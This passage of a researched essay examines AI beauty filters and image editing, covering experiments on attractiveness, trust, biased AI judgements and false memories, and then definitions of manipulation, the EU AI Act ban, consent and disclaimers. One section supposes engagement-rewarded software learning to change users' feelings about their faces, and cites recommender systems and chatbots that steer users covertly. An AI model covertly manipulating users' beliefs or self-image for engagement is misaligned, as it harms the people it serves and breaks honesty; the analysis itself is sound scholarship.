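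Raters of both sexes found the women more attractive than the men and the men more intelligent, and both gaps were wider among the filtered faces. The researchers also conclude that men thought women less intelligent with the filter than without it. This claim is less well supported because it comes from a second analysis that rescaled the ratings of original and filtered faces separately. The researchers acknowledge that this makes direct before-and-after comparisons inappropriate. Without the filter, men rated women as more trustworthy than men, but with it they rated the two about equally.

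### Filtered men on a dating app

Unlike the raters in that experiment, who had little reason to suspect a filter, people on dating apps have good reason to, since users there are trying to look good. In *Swipe right?*, Appel, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) showed 241 single women aged 20 to 28 the Tinder profiles of four men, each with a photograph, a name and an age. Each woman saw two original photographs and two that had been edited with FaceApp. Every man appeared in both versions across the study, but no woman saw both versions of the same man.

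On seven-point scales, the filter raised the men's attractiveness ratings from 3.36 to 5.14 (1.50 standard deviations) and lowered their trustworthiness ratings from 4.58 to 4.34 (0.23 standard deviations). Women's interest in dating them rose from 2.90 to 4.30 (1.03 standard deviations).

The researchers then split the effect on dating interest into parts:

$$\underbrace{1.41}_{\text{total}}\approx\underbrace{1.73}_{\text{through attractiveness}}-\underbrace{0.08}_{\text{through lower trust}}-\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

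The unexplained part of the effect may mean that some women thought the filtered men were vain, though the study didn't ask them. As with the slimming filter, splitting the effect into parts relies partly on correlation. The total effect doesn't, and it is large. Women trusted the filtered men slightly less but were much more interested in them.

A filter made faces seem more trustworthy in one experiment and less trustworthy in the other, perhaps because good looks raise trust while signs of editing lower it. Appel and colleagues chose their four men after a pilot study, dropping those whose edited pictures looked barely or extremely enhanced, so some of the women could probably see the remaining edits. But the researchers did not ask the women whether they had noticed the filter, and the experiments also used different apps, faces and raters, which could explain the different results.

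If the women noticed the filter, it did surprisingly little to put them off. Women who often edited their own photographs responded to it much as those who rarely did. But the study covers only four white men and one question about swiping, and it can't show what happens when a woman meets a man who doesn't look like his picture.

### Whether viewers can spot a filter

In *Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?*, Conwill, Anthony and Scheirer (2024) tested detection more directly. They applied 18 filters to 485 plain photographs of faces. Nine filters made traditional edits, such as smoothing the skin or slimming the face, and nine added obvious effects, such as a flower crown or a scuba mask. In one of their surveys, 479 Americans each looked at 100 pictures and said whether each face looked digitally altered.

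They said yes to 39% of the untouched photographs, 39% of those with widened eyes, 40% of those with altered noses, 41% of those with slimmed faces and 42% of those with smoothed skin. Only the strongest beauty filter, called Glamorous, had a somewhat higher figure, at 48%. If people had been unable to see the edits, the figures would have been the same as for the untouched faces, and most of them nearly were.

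The survey probably understates how well viewers can spot altered pictures. Participants said that 38% of the pictures with a digital pumpkin were unaltered, which suggests that quite a few were not paying attention or misunderstood the question. Careless answers pull all the percentages closer together. Viewers who know the person pictured should also do better than strangers, because they can compare the picture with the real face.

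Another worry is that people who see enough filtered faces will come to think of them as normal. Conwill and colleagues asked another group whether the faces looked strange, and smoothed faces seemed no stranger than untouched ones (32% for both). They take this as a sign that traditional edits have become a "new normal", but we would expect the same result if the edits were too slight to notice.

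To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary how many filtered faces people see. Laboratory evidence suggests this could matter. Conwill and colleagues cite 2003 experiments by Gillian Rhodes and others in which looking at distorted faces changed which faces people considered average and attractive. Those experiments showed adaptation over a short session, and nobody has shown that years of scrolling have the same effect. Conwill and colleagues also recorded how much their participants used social media, and found no meaningful pattern. This is weak evidence against a lasting shift, because if there were one, people who see more filtered faces should find them more normal.

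### Biased AI output and people's later judgements

People could also learn to see things other than faces differently. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether biased output from an AI system changes the judgements people then make on their own.

In their first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

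The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When a picture doesn't help a network predict a person's answer, the best prediction is the more common answer. To check this, the researchers trained it on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", and it labelled every group "more sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same slight bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

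Then 50 new people did the task with the network's help. They gave their own answer first, then saw the network's and could change their mind. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before people worked with the network to 61% by the last of six blocks. People who saw answers from other humans instead showed no such drift.

This was partly due to the network's more biased answers and partly to people's respect for AI. When the researchers passed the network off as another person, the final figure was only 55%. An earlier study, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, found a similar effect with AI readings of other people's emotions. Viewers' impressions of a person moved towards the AI's reading, even when the researchers had biased it.

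In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of the dots in a cloud was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by only about 2 points. In a follow-up with longer exposure, the effect grew to about 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. So people may not be good at telling when a biased system has affected them.

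The third experiment used pictures and is the closest to everyday life. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the AI images three at a time for a second and a half, and then chose again. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% after. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

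Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because they knew that the pictures showed financial managers. The researchers got the same result in their own follow-up, but they don't know how long the effect lasts, and they did not test beauty filters. Still, a filter that gives everyone the same nose produces biased output in much the same sense, and the experiment makes it more plausible that seeing enough of it would affect how people judge unfiltered faces.

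### AI edits and false memories

Psychologists have known for decades that information people receive after an event can change what they remember of it. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched films of car crashes and then estimated the cars' speed. According to *Visual memory*, a review of the field, they said 32 miles per hour if asked how fast the cars were going when they "contacted" each other, and 41 if the word was "smashed".

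Loftus also worked on an experiment with AI-edited pictures, described in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including holiday views, a wedding and politicians shaking hands. Each person then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set. One group saw the same photographs again. A second group saw them after AI had altered 12 of the 24, for example by adding soldiers or changing the time of day. A third saw the original photographs turned into five-second AI videos, and a fourth saw videos made from the altered set.

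Everyone then answered a question about each *original* photograph, with the relevant detail hidden, and said how confident they were. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory and "unsure" as neither right nor wrong. For the 12 photographs that the AI had altered in some groups, the results were:

| Second set of pictures | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 |
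| Videos of the originals | 2.8 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 |
| Videos of AI-edited photographs | 4.6 |

Edited videos doubled the number of false memories. But people who saw only the originals also got more than two answers wrong, so the edited videos account for about two extra errors and the edited photographs for one or two. People who saw edited videos were also more confident in their false memories, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the group that saw only originals.

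People saw each photograph for about five seconds, so they may never have noticed whether the bride was smiling in the original. They may have later relied on the edited version because it was the only one in which they noticed her expression, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the edit replaced a memory. This may not matter much in practice, since a witness who does the same thing in court is just as wrong. But it makes the result less surprising, and a stranger's wedding is easier to misremember than one's own.

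The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image". False memories formed despite the label, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that labels alone may not protect people. But all four groups saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. It also can't show whether people would be helped a lot by a label that named the change, such as "soldiers added", since "enhanced" hardly tells them that the content is different.

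Pataranutaporn and colleagues presented the work in April 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication since. An older experiment that used a different method gives some support. In that experiment, described in Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, researchers at University College Cork showed nearly 440 people deepfaked film clips, and about half misremembered the films. The general effect is probably real, because it fits earlier research on memory well, but the doubling comes from one experiment with 50 people per group.

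### When the subject chooses and the viewer doesn't

When a man edits his dating photo with FaceApp, he chooses the edit and still has the original. A woman who sees his profile had no say in the edit and can't remove it to check how he really looks, and she finds him more attractive than she otherwise would. His consent therefore doesn't settle whether the photo misleads her, and whether she could consent to the edit herself is a separate question.

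A filtered picture that misleads someone does not always harm them. A woman who swipes right on a man's filtered picture may waste an evening, or may like him anyway. The stakes are higher when an employer chooses between an applicant with a filtered photo and one without, because the person who loses out is the second applicant, who never used the filter or saw the picture.

People can also look again, years later, at photographs they appear in. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, asked 12 adults in Australia to bring their own photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and edit them with generative AI. Participants cared more about making a picture match how the moment had felt than about keeping it accurate. They readily changed the surroundings but rejected edits that affected a person's identity, and they were especially protective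 of faces.

Memory of those surroundings may be the easiest to distort. In the false-memory experiment, errors about the environment rose from 10% with the original photographs to 33% with edited videos, a larger proportional increase than for people or objects. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this as a 2.2-fold increase, but the averages they report give 3.5. Each group had only a few pictures, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

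Wu and colleagues did not test what their participants remembered afterwards. Someone who has turned a grey sky blue in a photo probably remembers doing so for a while, though Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people eventually forget. A friend who was on the same trip but receives only the edited picture never knew about the edit. That friend is in much the same position as the people in the experiment, except that the friend doesn't see the label.

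## When an alteration counts as manipulation

A man who edits his dating photo changes what women believe about him, and a phone that smooths every selfie changes what its owner believes about her skin. Whether either is manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers have not agreed on. One rough definition, influence by some route other than giving good reasons, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview. Dressing smartly for one occasion gives others little reason to believe anything about the wearer's everyday habits, but it would be odd to call it manipulative.

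### Four definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses can be general, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal. One of the paper's examples is a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook denied using this to target advertising.

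In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true and relevant, and a desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. On his account, someone who tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting is manipulating. In one example, Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. The risk is real, but he brings it up to make her too anxious to argue.

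For Noggle, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what the person exerting it considers ideal, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it to be false. So a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is not manipulating her, and an advertiser who believes his own advert is not manipulating his audience.

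Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator disregards. A person manipulates someone if he wants her to do, think or feel something and chooses a method of bringing that about without caring whether it will show her any reasons she has for it. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls this "indifference", because his earlier term, "carelessness", suggested laziness and many manipulators take great care. His example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which offers whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch it. He also replaces the manipulator's intention in the definition with the function of the influence, so a product can manipulate people even if nobody meant it to.

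The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the degree that it doesn't "sufficiently" engage people's ability to think a choice through. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, since some choices need more thought than others. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulation, a deer warning sign clearly isn't, and a website redesigned to steer customers towards the most expensive products is borderline.

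Klenk has a good objection to the first definition, which requires manipulation to stay hidden. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues would think, and she happens to notice what he is doing. By that definition he didn't manipulate her, though he behaved exactly as he would have with a more trusting customer. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they would call this a failed attempt at manipulation, and we can still blame the salesman for trying.

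### Deception, persuasion, nudges and honest mistakes

Deception is one way to manipulate people. A deceiver tries to make someone believe what he thinks is false, but he doesn't have to say anything untrue. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. A filtered dating photo is deceptive if the person who posts it expects viewers to take it as accurate, but it may deceive nobody if everyone on the app assumes that photos are edited.

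A persuader offers reasons that the other person can weigh. A dermatologist who explains why a mole should come off may change how a patient sees her skin, but the patient can ask questions and refuse. Coercion is just as open, but it leaves the person only one acceptable option. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. This seems too simple, since a woman can notice that her mother is trying to make her feel guilty, resent it and still be free to say no.

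A nudge is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, made to steer them without removing any options. Examples include adding nutrition labels and putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues think the labels are innocent because they help people reflect, but that the food placement is plausibly manipulative because it is meant to work on people who don't notice it. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* that nudges are harder to object to when they are fully transparent and have legitimate ends.

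Every camera has to turn sensor data into a picture, and no setting is perfectly neutral, but nobody has to make a camera narrow the jaw. A phone maker could defend such an alteration by pointing to the lack of a neutral setting, just as defenders of nudges often point out that a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

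A provider can also mislead people by honest mistake. Suppose engineers add a step that removes grain from pictures taken in poor light, and it also removes freckles. If they believed the result was closer to the real face, they did not manipulate anyone, just as a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. The company loses this excuse if users complain about the missing freckles and it keeps the step because the pictures are popular.

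### Four premises

These ideas can be combined into a test for AI that alters what people see:

1. The system changes a person's beliefs or standards about themselves or the world.
2. It does so by a route the person does not or cannot assess.
3. The provider aims at this change, or is careless of whether it serves the person.
4. The person ends up worse off by their own lights.

An alteration that meets the first three premises is manipulative, and one that meets all four is harmful manipulation.

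The first premise may seem too narrow, because much everyday manipulation works by pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, and needn't change what the target believes. Noggle himself admits in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that accounts based on trickery struggle with these tactics. An app could use them too, for instance by showing the prompt "Post without retouching?" whenever a user skips the filter. This might well be manipulation, but the pressure would come from the prompt, not the altered face, so it needs a separate test.

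The premise is broad enough to include an ordinary mirror, which also changes what people believe about themselves, but it isn't enough on its own to condemn anything. It also excludes some filters. Dog ears, for example, probably don't change anyone's idea of how a face should look, but people who had slimmed their own faces in the American experiment had a stronger desire to lose weight.

The second premise has to account for open manipulation. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. He also borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will miss a promotion. A slimming filter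 is a little like these cases, because it affects users even though they can see what it does.

These examples show that a person can notice an influence without being able to assess it. To assess an altered picture, she must be able to find out what changed, compare the result with the original, and have a fair chance to discount the difference. But we can't require her to be unmoved by it. Graphic warnings about smoking affect people who already know the risks, and they are not obviously manipulative. So a slider with a before-and-after button doesn't count as manipulation, even if the "after" picture makes the user feel worse. A drawback of this reading is that Zaire's case probably doesn't count either, so anyone convinced that the advertisers manipulate her has a reason to prefer Klenk's definition.

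Another worry is that hardly anyone understands how a phone produces a picture. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how engineers trained it, or even that it is running. They add that it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. For altered images, I think ignorance of the result matters. A user who knows that her camera narrows her jaw by a tenth can allow for it without knowing how the software works.

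The third premise includes carelessness, so it could cover almost anything. A company that offers a dog-ears filter only to keep people in the app doesn't care whether they have a reason to stay, and Klenk acknowledges that his view risks classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly. Requiring an intention to mislead, as Noggle does, would solve this problem but create a worse one, because a company could then avoid the charge by never finding out what its product does to people. It is better to keep carelessness and rely on the other premises to exclude the dog-ears filter, which hides nothing and changes nobody's standards.

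For the fourth premise, we need to compare the person's life with how it would otherwise have gone. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Jonathan Richens and others, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. If $W$ stands for how well things go for her by her own standards, she is harmed when

$$W_{\text{without the alteration}}-W_{\text{with the alteration}}>0$$

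The right baseline is how a user would have felt without the alteration, not how they felt before it, because people change anyway. An experiment with a control group can estimate the average effect, but not the effect on any one person.

It can be hard to tell whether a filter has harmed a woman, because it can change the standards she judges by. If it makes her want a narrower nose, she may be glad it gave her the idea, though her earlier self would have been appalled. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If the answers conflict, we may have to leave the question of harm open. We can still decide whether she was manipulated, because that depends only on the first three premises.

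Susser and colleagues would say that the fourth premise is redundant, because manipulation always harms people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own decisions. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a manipulated person usually still makes her own choice. Even if Buss is mistaken, it is useful to distinguish undermining someone's autonomy from harming her, so that we can say a hidden edit manipulated someone but left her no worse off.

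The fourth premise also covers only the person whose beliefs or standards change, so it leaves out third parties, such as a job applicant who loses to a rival who used a filtered photo.

### Influence that nobody intended

There is often no obvious intent to deceive behind a filter, and the people who tuned it may only have wanted users to keep opening the app. To handle such cases, Carroll and colleagues separate four things that definitions of manipulation often conflate: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

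A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what causes what. Suppose a company lets software choose how much to smooth each user's face and rewards it for the minutes she spends in the app:

$$\text{smoothing}\rightarrow\text{feelings about her bare face}\rightarrow\text{minutes in the app}$$

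If the software can increase the minutes of use by changing the user's feelings, it has an incentive to change them, even if nobody at the company has thought of this. It has more opportunity if the company rewards it for a whole year of use, because a gradual change in how the user sees herself then has time to increase the minutes. This example is invented, but other researchers have used the same kind of diagram to show that systems that recommend posts can have an incentive to change their users' preferences.

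Software with an incentive may never act on it, perhaps because it has too little data to discover that the method works. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they do not mean that it has a mind. One definition they discuss, by Henry Ashton, sets four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The smoothing software has alternatives and benefits from extra minutes. It is much harder to establish whether it foresees a change in the user's feelings, because engineers cannot easily read its model of the world, if it has one.

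If manipulation didn't require intent at all, it would include cases where software trying settings at random happens on a harmful, hidden one and never uses it again. These cases look more like accidents than manipulation.

Human behaviour suggests a middle way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only to aim to get his way and be reckless about how he does it. He may not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

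If Joan can manipulate people without a conscious plan, a company probably can too. One option in the encyclopedia is to trace an algorithm's manipulation back to designers who took too little care to prevent it. This option suits filters well because it leaves somebody responsible. A company that tunes a filter for engagement without checking what it does to users is careless in the sense of the third premise. If the company then learns that the filter makes people dislike their faces and keeps it running for engagement, it is hard to call the effect unintended.

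*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation by chatbots as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The definition leaves out intent and harm. It works well in experiments, where researchers give the chatbot its hidden objective and measure how far people's beliefs move. It is harder to apply to a commercial filter, because outsiders rarely know what the company tuned the filter to achieve.

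### Five cases

Five examples show where the definitions disagree:

- **Smoothing slider.** The user sets it herself and can see the original at any time.
- **Silent camera.** A phone smooths every selfie without telling its owner, because the maker knows that people prefer phones that flatter them.
- **Open slimming filter.** Everyone who uses it knows that the picture is false.
- **Therapist's filter.** A therapist shows a patient a flattering live picture of herself and explains that it is filtered. The therapist thinks the patient judges her real face too harshly and hopes the picture will give her confidence.
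- **Hidden edit.** A video platform secretly evens out a presenter's skin. Viewers believe that his skin really looks like that, but researchers can't measure any effect on their feelings or behaviour.

Assume that all the providers except the therapist care only about use and sales, and have never asked whether the pictures serve anyone.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Four premises |
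|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing slider | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Silent camera | Yes | Yes, if the maker wants owners to believe the picture | Yes | Yes | Yes, harm unknown |
| Open slimming filter | No | Only if the maker wants users to feel undue shame | Yes | Borderline | No, but it may harm |
| Therapist's filter | No | No | Only if she would use anything that worked | No | No |
| Hidden edit | An attempt at most | Only if the platform wants to mislead viewers | Yes, if it aims to affect viewers | Only if it aims to affect a choice | Yes, without measurable harm |

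Klenk's definition classifies the slider and the silent camera the same way, though most users would see a large difference between them. He can reply that manipulation, as he defines it, isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but deciding which filters to object to then requires a second theory.

The definitions differ most on the open slimming filter, which also has the best experimental evidence of harm. Under most of the definitions, the silent camera manipulates its owner, but there is very little evidence about how hidden smoothing affects people. So measuring how bad a filter makes people feel is a poor way to find out whether it manipulates them.

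Noggle and Klenk apply different tests to the therapist's filter. For Noggle, the same technique can be therapy or manipulation depending on which way the therapist means to move the patient. This therapist's use counts as therapy because she is trying to make the patient's feelings fit the facts better. For Klenk, it matters whether she chose the filter because it would help the patient see that her harsh judgement was mistaken. Klenk would call it manipulation if the therapist would have used anything that raised the patient's confidence.

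Suppose the therapist hides the filter. She now aims at a change the patient can't assess, so the first three premises hold even if the patient benefits. The case is mixed on Noggle's account, because the therapist induces a false belief about the picture to produce a more fitting emotion. Many philosophers would call this wrong to some extent, but accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong. That defence is weak if explaining the filter would have worked just as well.

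The hidden edit meets the first premise only because viewers form a false belief about the presenter's skin. If they never noticed his skin, the platform would at most have tried to manipulate them. Susser and colleagues require an influence on people's decisions, so they would probably not call the edit successful manipulation in either case.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes part of the wording of Article 5(1)(a), which sets three main conditions:

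1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion of behaviour.** The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The system must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
3. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

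The word "purposefully" seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while lawmakers were still negotiating the wording, interprets the word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. It argues that covertness is a good sign of manipulation but can mislead on its own. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This fits the words "objective or effect", and it means a company can't escape the ban just by showing that its software learned the technique by itself.

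The European Commission first published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) in February and issued the final version in July. The guidelines explain the ban and give examples, but they aren't binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what the AI Act means, according to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*.

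No ordinary beauty filter seems to meet all three conditions. The slimming filter fails the first, because its users chose it and know the picture is false. The silent camera may use a deceptive technique, which might lead its owner to post a picture or buy a phone when she otherwise wouldn't. But neither decision is likely to cause significant harm, which the Act's introductory text describes in terms of important effects on health or finances. A worse body image after one session with a filter probably isn't serious enough to qualify, and no study has shown that filters cause body dysmorphic disorder.

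A more sinister filter could count as manipulation, for example if an app secretly enlarged a user's nose in the camera preview, then showed her adverts for a clinic that pays the app for each patient. If she had an operation she would not otherwise have wanted, the app would have deceived her, distorted an important decision and exposed her to surgery for a flaw it invented. Regulators wouldn't have to wait for the operation, because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely.

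There is a good case for keeping the ban this narrow. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein supports a moral right not to be manipulated but warns that a general legal right could be vague and cover too much. He would start with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money.

The EU added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act in 2026, and both took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes new rules against systems that generate or alter certain realistic images and videos, partly to protect children. The rules target child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented, so they don't cover a filter that only smooths skin or slims a face.

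## What users, viewers and people in the picture consent to

By most tests, the slimming filter does not manipulate its users, because they choose it and know the picture is false. Pressing a button would not be enough for informed consent in medicine or research, though a company might argue that users have consented to whatever the filter does to them. A doctor has to tell the patient what a treatment involves (disclosure), and the patient has to grasp it (understanding). She must be free to refuse (voluntariness), her agreement covers only the treatment they discussed (specificity), and she can change her mind (withdrawal).

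### What a tap on a filter covers

Suppose a woman taps a slimming filter before taking a selfie. She has agreed to a changed picture, but it is much less clear that she has agreed to a changed standard for her own face:

| Element | A changed picture | A changed standard for her own face |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The preview shows the result | The preview can't show it |
| Understanding | Good for large changes, patchy for small ones | She may not notice it even afterwards |
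| Voluntariness | She could take the picture without the filter | She can't decide whether the picture affects her |
| Specificity | One filter on one picture | Every later look in the mirror |
| Withdrawal | She can switch off the filter and delete the picture | Switching off the filter may not undo it |

Even a filter user's consent to the picture can be incomplete. *Altered Images*, a paper on unrealistic images and beauty aspirations, describes an experiment in which more than half the participants failed to detect that a photograph was airbrushed. Many of those who did notice couldn't say what had changed, and believing that such editing is common didn't help. A filter user has the advantage of knowing her own face and can switch the filter off to compare, but she might still miss a change she never asked for. For example, Bold Glamour lightened people's skin as well as enlarging their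 eyes, and someone who used it to get bigger eyes didn't necessarily agree to lighter skin.

It is uncertain whether filters change people's standards for their own looks. A main theme of the review by Soman and colleagues is that the enhanced self becomes a new ideal. But in the first virtual make-up experiment, women with high self-esteem kept the same ideal and rated their actual looks lower. So the unwanted effect may be that users think less of their faces, not that they raise their standards. Users didn't consent to that effect either when they tapped.

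### Effects the user doesn't foresee

People can consent to a risk without expecting the harm to happen. A patient who hears that one operation in a hundred leads to an infection, and goes ahead, has accepted that risk even if she feels sure she'll be fine. If the surgeon knew the figure and didn't tell the patient, her consent was defective. If nobody knew of the risk, she agreed to an operation that might have unknown dangers, and the surgeon did nothing wrong by not mentioning this one.

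A user can consent to using a filter that may change how she sees her face, provided someone tells her that it may. How much a provider should tell her depends on what it knows or could easily find out. A hobbyist who makes one filter has little to disclose, but a company whose own research shows that a filter makes some users dislike their faces can't treat a tap on the filter alone as consent to that effect.

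An honest warning would be hard to write, though, because the effect of virtual make-up depended on a woman's self-esteem, and the two experiments gave conflicting results about which women it affected. A company could truthfully tell users little more than that some people feel worse about their looks after a few minutes with an idealising filter, and that nobody knows how long this lasts.

A sceptic could point out that ordinary choices often change people's standards without anyone asking for their consent. Someone who moves to a richer neighbourhood, for example, may start to find her furniture shabby. An unforeseen effect like this doesn't make her choice invalid, and nobody could collect consent to every influence. But that doesn't excuse a seller who knows about a particular harm and hides it.

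### Pressure to look filtered

Many users have good reason to feel they need a filter. *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* (Koskie, 2025) cites a study of 7.6 million photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, in which filtered pictures were more likely to get views and engagement. Filtered faces were also rated about half a point more intelligent in the halo experiment, so people who don't use filters may be at a disadvantage.

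A small invented model shows how this can trap people. Suppose looking better than everyone else is worth $b$ to a user, the filter costs her $c$ in worry about her real face, and a share $s$ of other people use one. If only relative looks matter, then:

$$\text{with the filter: } b(1-s)-c \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } -bs$$

Using a filter changes a person's outcome by $b-c$, however many others use one. If $b$ is larger than $c$, each person does better by using a filter. But when everybody uses one, nobody looks better than anyone else, and each person ends up with $-c$, which is worse than the zero they would have had if no one used filters.

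The model leaves out people who simply enjoy filters, and real benefits are not purely relative. It does show that millions of free choices are poor evidence that people want the result. This sort of pressure doesn't cancel anyone's consent, any more than an office dress code means that employees wear suits involuntarily. It is more serious when the provider creates the pressure. An app that shows filtered posts to more people has raised the cost of refusing, and its claim that users chose freely is weaker for it. (Teenagers may be less able to consent in the first place, which is a separate problem.)

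### Does knowing that an image is edited remove its effect?

The slimming-filter experiment suggests that knowing a picture has been altered doesn't remove its effect, since the participants had applied the filter themselves. Disclosure may therefore inform people without protecting them. Researchers have tested this more directly by putting disclaimers on pictures of other people.

*A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*, by Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills of York University in Canada, covers 15 experiments published before late February 2019. Women in these experiments saw images of thin models, with or without a disclaimer. According to YFile, the university's news site, 11 experiments found that disclaimers did not reduce body dissatisfaction, three found a medium-sized benefit, and one found a small-to-medium harm.

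Three of the 15 experiments found that labels helped, and small experiments can miss a real benefit, so YFile's summary that labels "do nothing" is slightly too strong. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a systematic review and meta-analysis, also calls the findings in this field "divergent" in its abstract. Still, if labels worked well, most of the experiments should have found a benefit.

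Some labels may also hurt the women they are meant to help. McComb and Mills found that warnings about the effects of an image increased dissatisfaction among women who already disliked their bodies. Labels that named the altered body part seemed to have the same effect. In one case, women with restrictive eating habits ate less after seeing a model with a warning than without one.

Eye-tracking studies have shown that labels can make women look more at the model's body. One of the researchers, writing in The Conversation, argues that even a picture women know to be fake shows them the standard by which they expect other people to judge them. If she is right, a label can correct what women believe about the model without changing how they expect to be judged, which is the source of the harm.

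Disclaimers from the person who posts the picture don't seem to work any better. *Exposing digital posing* (Livingston, Holland and Fardouly, 2020) found that such captions didn't reduce women's comparisons with the images or the effect on their mood and body dissatisfaction. The captions also made the woman in the picture seem less warm.

### Labels on newer images

*Filtering Trust* (2026) tested whether telling viewers about AI's role in pictures changes how the pictures affect them. In the study, 296 women who regularly used social media rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. The researchers told only one of two groups about AI's role. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them on either of two measures ($p=0.117$ and $p=0.693$). The informed women lost more trust in technology ($p=0.010$).

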